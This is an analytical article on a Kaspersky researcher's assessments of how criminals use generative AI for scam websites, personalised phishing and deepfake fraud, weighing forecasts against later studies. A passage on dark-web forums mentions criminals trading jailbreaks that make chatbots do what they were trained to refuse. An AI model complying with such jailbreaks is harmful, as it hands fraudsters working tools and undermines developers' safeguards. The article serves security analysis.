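# Vladislav Tushkanov on how criminals use generative AI

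## Who Tushkanov is and what he forecast in 2023

Vladislav Tushkanov is a machine-learning researcher at the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about what criminals gain from generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Broadly, he thinks it mainly makes existing crimes cheaper and larger in scale.

That last sentence summarises his texts in words that are not his. His closest remark is in Kaspersky's *The future of AI in cybersecurity*, a 2025 marketing text that quotes him at length. Tushkanov said there that criminals with skills work faster with AI, and that people without skills can do things they could not do before: "Instead of spending a month studying programming, they can just ask ChatGPT." (ChatGPT runs on a large language model, or LLM, a model trained on large amounts of text that writes prose and code.) "Cheaper"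 refers to the month of study saved. "Larger in scale" is a small inference, because attacks should increase if each criminal gets through more work and more people can join in. Kaspersky makes this point directly in the text around the quotation, but in its own words, not his. At the end of 2023, Tushkanov and three colleagues also wrote a sceptical forecast, in which they granted that criminals were taking up the new tools but doubted that this would change much.

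Tushkanov uses "uplift", or "capability uplift", to mean the gain in what a person of limited skill or resources can do with AI's help. Uplift fits the summary less well than speed does, because someone who could not write malicious software last year but can this year is a new attacker from the victim's side, even if the software is of an old type. "Existing crimes" therefore refers to kinds of crime, and the number of people who commit them may well grow.

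### His work, and which words are his

Tushkanov came to the subject from language technology. On his author page, Kaspersky describes him as a data scientist who applies natural language processing (software that handles human language) to the company's products and is also interested in psychology. He was lead data scientist in May 2023, research development group manager by late 2024, and head of the AI Technology Research Centre by December 2026. Kaspersky says the centre's data scientists and machine-learning engineers work with threat experts and infrastructure specialists. He also appears in press texts under looser labels, such as "security expert".

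Tushkanov's public views come from three kinds of source, and some are better evidence of what he thinks than others. Claims in the articles he signed, mostly on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, are his own. In Kaspersky forecasts and marketing texts that quote him as an expert, only the quoted words are his. Newspapers also quote him, usually for a sentence or two, and those remarks may come from a press statement rather than a conversation.

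Kaspersky's predictions for 2026, as IT-Online reported them, include the claim that attackers will use AI across most stages of the kill chain, the sequence of stages in a cyberattack from gathering information to the final damage or theft. This claim is the company's, though it appears just above Tushkanov's name and is easy to mistake for his. His own quotation, which is longer in Kaspersky's version, is about defenders. He expects them to use AI agents, which are LLMs connected to tools that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The agents would scan a company's systems for weaknesses and gather the context, so that human analysts could spend their time on decisions. He mentions attackers only briefly, to acknowledge that they use AI tools.

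### The forecast for 2024

The forecast appeared in December 2023 in Kaspersky's *Story of the year*, a report on the impact of AI on cybersecurity and part of the company's annual series of predictions. The French edition, *Récit de l'année*, lists Vladislav Tushkanov first among its four authors, followed by Victor Sergeev, Andrey Ochepovsky and Yuliya Shlychkova. No passage is credited to any one of them, so nobody can safely quote a sentence as Tushkanov's alone.

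The fifth of the nine predictions has the heading "Generative AI will make no groundbreaking difference to the threat landscape in 2024". ("Threat landscape" is the trade's term for the mix of attacks that people and organisations face.) The four authors still expected some change. In the same list they predicted that scammers would make more use of AI-generated visuals, and they said that attacks or victims might increase as a result. They gave no numerical threshold for a groundbreaking difference, which makes the forecast hard to score.

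Part of the evidence came from messages about generative AI that a Kaspersky team called Digital Footprint Intelligence found throughout 2023 on the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach) and in underground channels on the messaging app Telegram. People there discussed generating malware, automating replies on criminal forums, and building chatbots for criminal use, such as WormGPT. They also traded jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. One user shared code that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written for processing stolen data. That example is fairly representative of how generative AI helped criminals, by doing some of the clerical work that follows a theft.

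Jailbreaks drew interest because the most capable models in 2023 were closed. Users reached them through the developer's servers, and the developer could cut off access. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, outside the developer's control.

The messages are limited evidence for the forecast. They show interest and experimentation, but the four authors called them "numerous" without giving a count, and did not connect any of them to a victim or a sum of money. The lack of impressive examples doesn't prove much either, because a gang with a working method has little reason to post it.

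Kaspersky's staff had also tried the models themselves. In their experience, LLMs often hallucinated (produced convincing falsehoods) on anything beyond very basic tasks, and a search engine was a more efficient source for most of the hacking advice. An LLM also hallucinated when staff asked it to flag suspicious phishing links. The authors described no test to support their more general conclusions. Security specialists find a search engine quicker partly because they know what to search for. Beginners may not, and they are the people who matter when assessing uplift.

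The forecast rests on a judgement, drawn from this evidence, that in many cases the technology was "still not good or easy enough to use" and that in others defenders would gain as much as attackers.

They applied this to fraud as well as to hacking, and the fraud terms need definitions:

- Phishing is deceiving people with fake messages or websites so that they hand over passwords, money or data. Spear phishing is phishing written for one chosen person or organisation.
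- In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.
- A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not.
- Voice cloning is producing speech in a particular person's voice with AI. Kaspersky also calls the result a "voicefake".
- An artifact is a trace that an LLM leaves in published text, such as an apology for refusing a request. The authors' own example was a LinkedIn post with "As an AI language model, I cannot…" in the middle of a paragraph.

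The authors expected phishing messages to be better written but doubted that writing quality was what held serious criminals back. They thought a believable deepfake took more skill and effort than ordinary criminals could usually manage.

One reason for the forecast, that the tools were too weak or too awkward, was an observation about 2023 and stops holding as they improve. The other, that defenders gain as much as attackers, could hold however good the tools get, provided defenders really do keep pace. By 2025 Tushkanov was describing beginners who could do what had been beyond their abilities, and in its forecast for 2027 Kaspersky expects attacks involving AI agents to become increasingly common, as Gibson reported in *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026). Any remaining scepticism from 2023 therefore has to rest mostly on the argument about defenders.

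### The "double-edged sword" and the longer list of 2025

The press release for Kaspersky's report *Cybersecurity in the AI era* (2023) came out on 11 December and quoted only Tushkanov. He called AI in cybersecurity "a double-edged sword" because it strengthens defences but attackers also use it to "craft more sophisticated assaults". His comment sounds more worried than the forecast, which the release also restates.

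Tushkanov's quotation is worded differently in the US edition, Kaspersky's *Cybersecurity in the AI era*. The international text has "the same dynamism poses risks", while the American one has "it also poses risks". The meaning barely changes, but somebody evidently edited his quoted words, so it would be rash to base an account of his views on an adjective like "sophisticated".

The release also changed the argument for the forecast. The report gave two reasons: much of the technology was not yet good enough for criminals to use, and defenders gained as much from AI as criminals did. The release omits the first reason and says that, compared with criminals, defenders have "the same or even more advanced tools".

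In 2025 the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported that Kaspersky had raised "urgent concerns" about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks across Asia and the Pacific. Tushkanov said criminals were using AI to create phishing content, develop malware and run social engineering attacks (attacks that manipulate people) with deepfakes. In a press statement he added weaknesses specific to LLMs, attacks through the AI supply chain, and "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI tools by employees, which can leak sensitive data. The Deccan Herald article also uses the phrase "double-edged sword", though this time not in a quotation from him.

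The list is mostly consistent with the 2023 forecast, although it can look like a change of mind. The 2023 report already described phishing, malware and deepfakes as things criminals were doing or exploring, and it also covered leaks through employees' chatbots and the weaknesses of LLMs. The clearest addition is the supply chain, where Kaspersky's researchers had found malicious AI models in public repositories. The newspaper version leaves out how large these threats are. "Criminals use AI for phishing" and "AI has not transformed phishing" can both be true, and in 2023 Tushkanov and his three co-authors claimed something close to both. The first claim sounds alarming without the second, so most of the difference from 2023 is press-release tone.

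Tushkanov's comments on uplift in the marketing text differ in substance from his earlier position. In 2023, he and his co-authors held that a search engine was better than an LLM for most hacking advice. In 2025, he held that asking ChatGPT could replace a month of learning to program. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since hacking advice and programming are different things, but the later one implies a much higher estimate of how much an LLM helps a beginner. Better models are the likely reason. In the same text, he still said that "we shouldn't think 'all is lost, cybercriminals will hack everyone now,'" because defenders had received the same boost in efficiency.

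### What Kaspersky sells

Kaspersky sells defences against the attacks that Tushkanov assesses. At the end of 2023 it counted nearly 200,000 corporate clients. Kaspersky says the job of the research centre he came to head is enhancing "our solutions", and its *20 years of AI expertise* promotes a "fully AI-powered portfolio" to small and large firms. The forecasts also serve as publicity. The company's AI predictions for 2026 ran in the advertisement section of the Vietnamese newspaper Viet Nam News as *8 predictions by Kaspersky on how AI is shaping threats and cyberdefence* (2026).

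A security company gains when customers worry, so its warnings need evidence beyond its own word. Some of Kaspersky's claims lack that evidence. In the 2025 marketing text, the company cited its own survey, in which most security professionals had noticed more attacks in 2024 than the year before, and attributed the rise to AI's move to a "central" role in attacks. The survey result may be sound, but the text contains no evidence for the explanation.

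CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается* ("The planning horizon is shrinking", 2026), the Russian announcement of the forecast for 2027, reports more than 92,000 attacks in the first five months of 2026 by malware disguised as AI services and agents. Criminals were exploiting the popularity of AI products, which they could do without using AI themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI adds to their abilities.

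Kaspersky's commercial interest in the scepticism is harder to judge. The claim that criminals' tools were not yet good enough deserves extra trust, because it gives customers no reason to buy anything. But the claim that AI helps defenders as much as attackers serves Kaspersky's interest, because customers have to buy AI defences to get that benefit. The finding that an LLM hallucinated about phishing links also suits Kaspersky, which sells its own specialised phishing detector. None of this makes the claims false, but Kaspersky's interest is strongest in the argument about defenders, which the later scepticism relies on.

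The same business also makes Tushkanov's assessments valuable. Kaspersky said in 2025 that it was using AI to analyse more than 460,000 malicious samples a day, and few researchers outside the industry see criminal activity on that scale. His signed articles describe tests and name examples, so a reader can draw on that access without relying on the sales material around it.

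## Phishing messages and scam websites written by language models

Tushkanov's most detailed text on this subject is *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, an article he published on Securelist in October 2024. It deals more with websites than emails, specifically fake login pages that collect passwords and fake shops that take money for goods they never send.

### How an LLM helps to build scam sites

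A scammer who wants hundreds of fake sites needs a domain name, a certificate (which lets the browser open an encrypted connection), hosting and content for each one. Before LLMs, scripts could handle the first three by generating and registering the names, obtaining the certificates and publishing the sites through free hosting services.

The text was harder to automate. Scammers could write it by hand, which is slow, or reuse it on every site, which makes the sites easy to find. They could also run one text through a "synonymizer", a program that swaps words for synonyms and tends to produce bad prose. An LLM writes a different, passable text for every page with almost no labour. Tushkanov claims that this removes the last obstacle to fully automating the creation of "dozens, even hundreds" of pages.

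Language models can give every scam page new wording, which makes simple filters that look for phrases from earlier scams, a common kind of detection, much less effective. Some scammers also disguise the words they can't avoid. One page aimed at users of the KuCoin exchange replaced the "g" in "Login" with a look-alike symbol, which people can read easily but a program comparing characters does not match. Tushkanov concludes that defenders need to analyse a page's metadata (information about the page, as opposed to its wording) or structure, or use machine learning, which can detect overall resemblance to earlier scams.

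Later work partly supports him on structure. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs produce fake pages for Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. About 73% of the pages fell into the dominant cluster of similar-looking screenshots for the model that produced them. The code shared patterns too. The models copied button styling faithfully but often left out the fonts and line spacing of forms. A detector could look for such patterns no matter how much the text varies. Some of the resemblance must come from the set-up, though, because the researchers kept asking for the same four brands.

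Their results also show that ignoring the text is not enough to detect phishing pages. Phishpedia, a detector that recognises brands by their logos, caught only 15.5% of the generated pages, largely because most of them had no recognisable logo. It caught 53.1% of the pages from real phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use, which often include the genuine logo file.

### The traces that careless scammers leave

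When scammers automate a lot and check little, remarks that the LLM addressed to its user end up on the published page. These are the artifacts that give the article its title. Tushkanov's examples include:

- Refusals and apologies. One page aimed at cryptocurrency users contained the sentence "I cannot provide specific articles on demand."
- "While I can't…, I can certainly…" constructions, which turn down a request and offer something weaker. A page about the BitMart exchange offered general steps for logging in to "a typical online platform like BitMart".
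- Knowledge-cutoff dates, after which a model has no information about the world. A fake site for the cryptocurrency service Rocket Pool mentioned "my knowledge cutoff in September 2021".
- Favourite words. OpenAI's models were known for overusing "delve" and phrases like "ever-evolving world", and both turned up on a page about Ledger wallets.
- Leftovers in meta tags, the part of a page's code that describes it to search engines and that visitors don't normally see. On a page imitating a cryptocurrency exchange, the tags held an apology for not having enough information to write a description.

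Refusals left in the text, such as an apology for being a language model, are close to proof that a model wrote it, because a person writing a scam by hand would have no reason to include one. The words that language models favour are much weaker evidence. Tushkanov calls them "pretty strong indicators", though not a guarantee, but IT-Online published a version of the research in which they are not considered strong signs. The IT-Online version seems more accurate, since plenty of marketing copy written by people uses the same words.

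Some artifacts also reveal how the scammer worked. A page aimed at users of the MetaMask wallet contained an apology for a previous response "not meeting your word count requirement". Either a person had asked for a longer text in the same chat, or a program had checked the first answer's length and requested another. Tushkanov thinks a program is more likely, because a person formatting the page would probably have noticed the apology. His inference is reasonable, but it is based on one sentence.

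He also writes that cutoff dates help to estimate when scammers created the content and how long a campaign lasted, though the estimates are rough. For example, the page that mentions September 2021 may have been written with GPT-3.5, which had that cutoff and, according to Kaspersky's 2023 report, debuted in November 2022. If so, the scammer generated the text at least fourteen months after the date on the page. The cutoff sets no latest date, because people go on using old models, but Tushkanov had found the page by October 2024. That leaves a window of almost two years.

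Similarly, a cutoff of January 2023, which he found on a fake MetaMask page, means the text was written after that date, once the developer had released the model. The text isn't necessarily newer than the page with the 2021 date. The MetaMask page belonged to the same campaign as a Coinbase page that gave a cutoff of January 2022. That one-year gap is between the two models' training data and doesn't show how long the campaign ran, since a scammer with access to both models could have made both pages on the same day. Dating the pages this way also assumes that each model gave its own cutoff correctly, which LLMs don't always do.

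### What the examples leave open

The article establishes that some scammers were using LLMs to fill websites in bulk, but it gives no count of these sites, no estimate of their share of all scam sites, and no figures for victims or losses. According to IT-Online, the experts analysed "a sample of resources", and most of the phishing examples they had seen targeted users of cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets. The same press text describes criminals as "increasingly" using LLMs. That may well be true, but the examples can't show an increase without an earlier period for comparison.

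Another problem with the method is that it finds only scammers careless enough to leave artifacts. Scammers can remove these by proofreading the page or adding a line of code that deletes any sentence containing "language model". The examples therefore probably understate how many scammers used LLMs and make those who did look clumsier than they were.

Netcraft, another security company, did publish figures for the same year. According to Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024), Netcraft saw signs of LLM-written text on tens of thousands of sites, and the number of websites with AI-generated text grew 3.95-fold between March and August 2024. These counts suggest that Tushkanov's examples are part of a wider pattern. However, they depend on recognising LLM text, so they could change because the text became easier or harder to recognise, even if the amount of it stayed the same.

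Tushkanov warned that LLM text would become harder to tell from human writing, that scammers could replace telltale words automatically, and that future models might not produce the same patterns as those available in 2024. He considered generic material such as marketing copy especially hard to identify as machine-written, and most of the scam pages he examined resembled such material. He recommended security software that analyzes text together with metadata and other attributes.

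By 2025, Kaspersky was reporting in Securelist's *New trends in phishing and scams* that criminals were using AI website builders, which copy the design of a legitimate site and generate its sign-in forms. Some of the resulting sites were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Others were generic templates that nobody had checked, and a few had sign-in forms for brands that don't offer a sign-in page. Kaspersky concluded that these tools lower the barrier to entry for criminals. In June 2026, CNews reported that Kaspersky had also found phishing against companies that used an AI platform for web development.

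These findings are the company's, and the expert whom Kaspersky (2025) quoted on the new trends was Olga Altukhova, not Tushkanov. The findings fit his account of uplift well, but they are again examples without a count. Kaspersky's large published totals don't provide one. *Phishing and spam* reports that the company blocked 554 million attempts to follow phishing links in 2025, but that figure covers all phishing, with or without AI.

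### Do better-written messages matter?

Kaspersky's 2023 report acknowledged that LLMs can make phishing emails more persuasive but gave two reasons why this might not matter much. High-profile business email compromise is "most likely" the work of skilled criminals, who don't need help with writing. Filters also usually block spam based on its metadata, so better wording doesn't get it through.

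Data on real emails partly supports the first reason. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that LLMs wrote 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025, but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages, which take the most skill, Columbia Engineering reported. The lead author also said that attackers were mainly fixing typos and grammar "rather than altering attack strategies", which is close to what the 2023 authors had expected. However, the use of LLMs for about half of the spam suggests that wording may make some difference to it.

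The 2023 argument covers expensive fraud against companies and mass mailings, but it leaves out messages written for one ordinary person. Few criminals used to send those, because researching someone and writing to them takes too much time for a small theft.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), tested this middle case. They ran the experiment in 2024 on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that these would be simulated phishing. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

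| Email | Who wrote it | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | Spammers, edited by the researchers | 12% |
| One email shared by the whole group | Human experts | 54% |
| A different email for each person | AI alone | 54% |
| A different email for each person | AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool used GPT-4o to search the web for each person and compile a profile, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email from it. The profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. Doing the same by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, while the tool cost about four cents.

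The difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is less certain, because with groups this small the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The tasks also differed. The experts wrote one invitation to a research project, broad enough to suit everyone in a group of academics, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. The shared email did equally well, which suggests that personal details may add little when the recipients have a lot in common. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared email would fail with a more mixed audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

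The 54% rate also doesn't carry over to other settings. The participants had told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made them easy to find and to write for, and they were expecting emails. In an earlier experiment at a large organisation, reported in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 684 people received LLM-written emails. About 13% clicked, and 5% went on to enter data. Human-written emails did about equally well overall. LLMs therefore roughly matched people in both experiments, but the rates at which recipients fell for the emails differed widely.

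In Heiding and colleagues' pilot, email providers blocked several of the ordinary spam messages, and the failure notices cited the content of the messages, not the sender's infrastructure. No filter blocked an AI-written email. This counts against the 2023 claim that wording hardly affects filtering, but it is not a fair test of filtering by metadata, because the team sent its emails in batches of ten from carefully prepared domains, which a mass mailer can't do. However, the researchers estimate that a domain lasts for about 100 emails before filters flag it and costs about a dollar to replace. If so, blocking on metadata adds about a cent to the cost of each email, which would not stop many people.

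For criminals, cheap personalisation mostly changes the scale of phishing, because they can use the same old trick on more people. For recipients, it also changes the quality of the messages. Someone who used to be worth only a generic message, the kind that 12% clicked on, can now get the kind that criminals reserved for valuable targets. The 2023 argument does not account for this, because it was based on the assumption that the people who could use good writing already had it.

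Estimates of profit support the same conclusion, though they rest on guesses. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a theft brings in $136 and that clicks lead to thefts as often as they lead to conversions in legitimate marketing, where the median rate is 2.35%. For a criminal who could otherwise earn the global average wage, the expert method yields about $1 an hour more than that wage and the automated method $98 more, before the roughly $16,000 it costs to build the tool. With American wages and the lowest conversion rate they considered, even the automated method loses money. But it did better financially than the manual methods under every assumption they tried.

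Criminals seem to have taken up the idea. In the 2025 Securelist article, Kaspersky reported that attackers were using AI tools to gather data from social media and company websites, then posing as the victim's managers or HR staff in messages that included details of how the company works. It gave no figures for how often this succeeds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reported that EvilTokens, a criminal phishing-as-a-service group, had increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026 and was using AI for personalisation as well as volume. Without a starting number, the size of the operation is unknown.

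### LLMs as phishing detectors

The sceptical forecast for 2024 also depended on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. Tushkanov had tested one version of this idea in May 2023, in Securelist's *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?*. The technology is now out of date, but the experiment is a good example of how he checks a claim.

His team gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the addresses of 2,322 phishing pages and 2,943 safe ones, but not the pages themselves. When the team asked whether a link led to a phishing site, the model flagged 87.2% of the phishing links and 23.2% of the safe ones. The team suspected that the word "phish" was making the model flag too many links, so it asked instead whether the link was safe to visit. The results got worse, with the model flagging 93.8% of the phishing links and 64.3% of the safe ones.

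Phishing links are rare, so most of the model's alarms would be false in practice, even though it detects 87% of phishing links. If one link in 1,000 is phishing, a set of 100,000 links contains 100 phishing links and 99,900 safe ones. The model would catch 87 of the 100 and raise false alarms on about 23,200 of the safe links, so fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms would be correct. About three quarters of its alarms were correct in the test, but only because nearly half the links were phishing. Tushkanov called the false-alarm rate unacceptable and pointed to an older, purpose-built system that had detected about 85% of phishing links with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

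He also checked whether the model's verdicts were stable and its explanations true. When the team asked the same question twice about each of 200 links, 4.5% of the verdicts changed. Some explanations cited evidence the model could not have had, such as a lookup of who had registered the domain. He concluded that the model, like an intern, reasoned well about phishing but needed supervision.

Better models given more information soon got better results. Researchers at NTT Security Japan gave GPT-4 the content of each page as well as its address. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT shows promise in detecting phishing sites* reports that, in a test on 1,000 phishing sites and 1,000 others, the model caught 98.4% of the phishing sites, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct. This means it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the other sites. If one site in 1,000 were a phishing site, still only about 1 alarm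 in 18 would be correct.

In newer results from Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, and the ten it missed were all conventional rather than AI-written. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still make no mistakes on 18 emails about one time in twenty. Detection also depended heavily on the model, with GPT-4o flagging only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to participants.

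Even with a very good detector, a defender spends more on each phishing email than the attacker does. The same researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a 2025 model costs between $3 and $9, and that about 1% of all emails are phishing. A defender therefore pays roughly 30 to 90 cents for each phishing email that arrives, while the attacker paid five cents to write and send it. The researchers think screening can still be worth the money in some circumstances, because the thefts it prevents cost more. That is a reasonable case for buying the defence, but it falls short of the equal gains that the 2023 forecast assumed.

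## Deepfakes and cloned voices in fraud

Criminals use deepfakes and cloned voices either to prepare video or voice messages in advance or to change their own face or voice during a live call.

A prepared fake is easier to make than a live one. The criminal needs footage or recordings of the person, suitable software, and time to redo whatever looks or sounds wrong. But viewers can't ask questions of a finished video, so it works best where the audience only watches. In fake cryptocurrency giveaways, for example, a celebrity seems to promise viewers double whatever they send.

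A live deepfake lets a criminal hold a conversation while posing as an executive who wants a payment, a relative in trouble or a bank customer going through an identity check. The software has to convert video or audio almost instantly, and the criminal has to act the part with no chance to correct mistakes. Kaspersky's 2025 article *How phishers and scammers use AI* recommends asking the other person on a suspicious video call to turn sideways or make a complicated hand movement, which usually reveals the fake.

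Kaspersky's *Don’t believe your ears* (2023) describes a voice-changing method that uses two recordings. One part of a neural network extracts the words from the first, another extracts the character of the voice from the second, and a third combines them into new speech.

### Tushkanov on the criminal market in 2023

Tushkanov's only signed article on deepfakes appears to be Kaspersky's *How real is deepfake threat?* (May 2023). His other remarks are short quotations in press texts, so most of the assessments below come from Kaspersky as a company.

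For the article, his team searched criminal forums on the dark web and found far more people looking for deepfake makers than offering the service. Buyers wanted perfect sound that matched the picture, and many were planning cryptocurrency scams. One wanted a video to get past the facial check at the Binance exchange. Sellers asked between $300 and $20,000 per minute of video. The top price was for a fake of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with delivery in under two weeks. Tushkanov expected the demand to attract more suppliers and predicted a significant increase in incidents involving high-quality deepfakes.

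The team picked its most striking examples by hand, so the prices are what some sellers asked, and nobody knows what buyers paid. The shortage of suppliers also implies that good deepfakes were hard to make, since buyers would not otherwise have been searching for specialists. The same evidence therefore fits both Tushkanov's warning in May and the sceptical forecast he and his co-authors published in December.

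Six days after Tushkanov's article, Kaspersky's *Top three deepfake threat scenarios users face in 2023* (2023) drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same research. It describes deepfakes as "an extremely rare threat", partly because the price of one minute "can start from 20,000 US dollars". In Tushkanov's article, $20,000 was the highest price for a minute of video and $300 was the lowest, which many more criminals can afford.

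In Kaspersky's *A spike in demand* (2023), Tushkanov also pointed out that criminals had already used faked voices to steal $243,000 from a British energy firm and $400,000 in the United Arab Emirates. The British case dates from 2019, well before ChatGPT. The fraudsters phoned three times, and each time the firm's chief executive recognised his boss's German accent and manner of speaking. He became suspicious and withheld a second payment because they called from an Austrian number.

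### What changed between the two forecasts

In the December 2023 report, Kaspersky's four authors considered image, video and voice generation much more mature than criminals' use of LLMs. Criminals had already used this technology in a cryptocurrency scam with a fake Elon Musk, in extortion, and against businesses and banks that identify customers by voice. But a believable fake took skill and effort that the authors thought ordinary criminals lacked, and sometimes the computing power of a video production company.

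Kaspersky discussed deepfakes again in its January 2026 forecast. The main version quotes Tushkanov on defenders, but in the Asia-Pacific version, which appeared in Digital Terminal's *Kaspersky Predicts AI Will Reshape Both Cyber Threats and Defences in 2026*, he said that attackers use AI to "create highly convincing fake content". He did not mention deepfakes by name or compare live fakes with prepared ones, and the more detailed claims are attributed to the company rather than to him.

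| | December 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake | A believable one takes a lot of skill and effort | Non-experts can make a mid-quality one in a few clicks |
| Picture and sound | Not compared | The picture is already good; sound has the most room to improve |
| Live fakes | Not assessed separately | Improving, but still for advanced users; wide adoption unlikely, with growing risk in targeted attacks |
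| Labels on AI content | Laws and providers' policies will increasingly require them | No common standard, and existing labels are easy to bypass or remove |

The skill barrier had fallen for ordinary prepared fakes. It is less clear how far it had fallen for convincing ones, because the 2023 statement was about "believable" fakes and the 2026 forecast is about "mid-quality" ones, so both could be true.

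For mass fraud, though, a mid-quality deepfake may be enough. A scammer who shows a video to a million people can make money even if nearly all of them recognise it as fake. On 18 December 2023, a week after the press release for the sceptical forecast, Kaspersky (2023) reported finding more than 300 fraudulent investment apps and hundreds of fake endorsement videos featuring deepfakes of prominent people. The difficulty of making a believable fake had not stopped scammers from producing these videos in bulk, whatever their quality.

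People may also be worse at spotting fakes than they think. In a Kaspersky survey of employees in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa, 51% said they could tell a deepfake from a real image, but only 25% did so in a test, according to Zawya's *Deepfakes for sell Kaspersky warns of security concerns in the AI age*. The test used two images of one actor, so guessing should have given about 50%. The lower score suggests that the fake looked more real than the genuine image, or that many people didn't choose. One pair of images can't measure how well people detect deepfakes in general.

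By 2023, faking a voice already took much less skill than it once had. *Don't believe your ears* describes free tools that required programming experience and gave mediocre results, but also a commercial service, ElevenLabs, that needed only about five minutes of recordings and the text to be spoken. The December report groups voices with video, so it overstates how hard voices were to fake.

Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini found in *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*, written for the security company Trend Micro, that by 2025 many services needed only a few seconds of speech to clone a voice. They called the market for AI voices "extremely mature", which seems to conflict with Kaspersky's view that sound has the most room to improve. Both could be right if people can hear the remaining flaws in a video but not over a bad phone line.

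Some voice fraud doesn't require cloning. Kaspersky's *Phishing evolves with AI and stealth* (2025) describes automated calls in which an AI voice poses as a bank's security team and asks for the one-time code that protects an account. The customer has never heard the bank's staff, so any natural voice will do. Kaspersky also found phishing sites that requested access to the phone's camera to capture the victim's face, which the victim can't change as they could a stolen password.

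The 2023 prediction that work on watermarks would continue was correct, but the results have done little against fraud. Such labels work only if the criminal chooses a tool that adds them and then leaves them in place. Sancho and colleagues list one voice service that embeds a watermark in its audio, and a face-swapping app that removes its watermark for customers on a paid plan. Kaspersky considers removal especially easy with open-source models. Even a label that survives would be weak evidence of fraud because, as the company also noted, major brands now use AI-generated material in their advertising.

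### Live fakes

In *Don't believe your ears*, Kaspersky wrote that live fakes needed resources only large corporations had, and that fraudsters would not be able to keep up. But about two years later, in September 2025, Kaspersky (2025) reported dark web advertisements for live video fakes from $50 and live voice fakes from $30.

The company's headline claim that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper compares the highest price from 2023, $20,000, with the lowest from 2025, $50. The lowest price fell sixfold, from $300 to $50, though even this comparison is rough because the earlier prices were per minute. However, the cheaper services were advertised as live, which the earlier ones were not.

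The advertisements are weak evidence that the services work. Kaspersky's own experts suspected that many of them were scams aimed at other criminals.

Trend Micro's evidence suggests that prices on criminal markets may not matter much. Sancho and colleagues found that some deepfake tools made for criminals that they had seen in 2024 were no longer in use by 2025, and that criminals were discussing ordinary software instead. Voice cloning cost as little as $5 a month, and free software could swap faces during a video call. Online services had also largely removed the need for a powerful computer, one of the three obstacles from the 2023 report.

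It is harder to judge how much skill a live deepfake requires. In November 2024, a forum user shared a tutorial for a free face-swapping tool, including how to use it on live webcam video. The Trend Micro researchers thought it was detailed enough for any reader to follow. A month later, another criminal was selling instructions and software for passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, financial apps and online casinos. Material like this weakens Kaspersky's claim that live deepfakes remain a tool for advanced users, because a beginner no longer has to work out the set-up alone. But the criminal still has to know enough about the company to speak convincingly as someone's boss.

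*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho, describes criminals combining stolen documents with live face-swapping to pass banks' video checks. It gives no number of successful cases. For 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho expected "incremental" change, with better quality and lower costs but no sudden surge. Kaspersky similarly forecast growing risk in targeted attacks without wide adoption. Both forecasts come from companies that sell security products, so their restraint deserves some weight.

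By April 2024, Tushkanov had said in the Zawya text that high-quality deepfake technology was not yet widely available, but that impersonating someone's voice in real time was one of its most likely uses. In 2025, Kaspersky described a call of this kind in Florida, where a woman lost $15,000 when she heard what she took to be her daughter crying after a car accident.

Tushkanov gave the example of a finance worker at a multinational firm who sent fraudsters $25 million after a video conference with a deepfake of the firm's chief financial officer. The firm was the engineering company Arup, and the worker was in Hong Kong. The case shows how much money fraudsters can make with a deepfake, but this one may not have been generated live. Fraudsters can also play prepared footage into a meeting if the victim mostly listens, and it is unclear from Tushkanov's description which method they used.

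The 2023 report doubted the abilities of ordinary criminals, not of a well-organised gang, so the Arup fraud does not refute it either. But the fraud does undermine the argument that high prices kept businesses safe. Even at $20,000 a minute, ten minutes of video would have cost $200,000, less than 1% of what the fraudsters took. Price mattered for small thefts, which cheaper tools make worthwhile.

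### Losses

The best recent figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI. Losses from these totaled $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. By comparison, victims reported losing about ten times as much, $8.6 billion, to investment fraud of all kinds.

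The $893 million covers every use of AI, including chatbots that write emails and romance-scam scripts, so it is not a total for deepfakes. Victims of distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, reported losing just over $5 million, which is about 0.6% of the AI-linked total and about a fifth of the amount taken in the Arup fraud.

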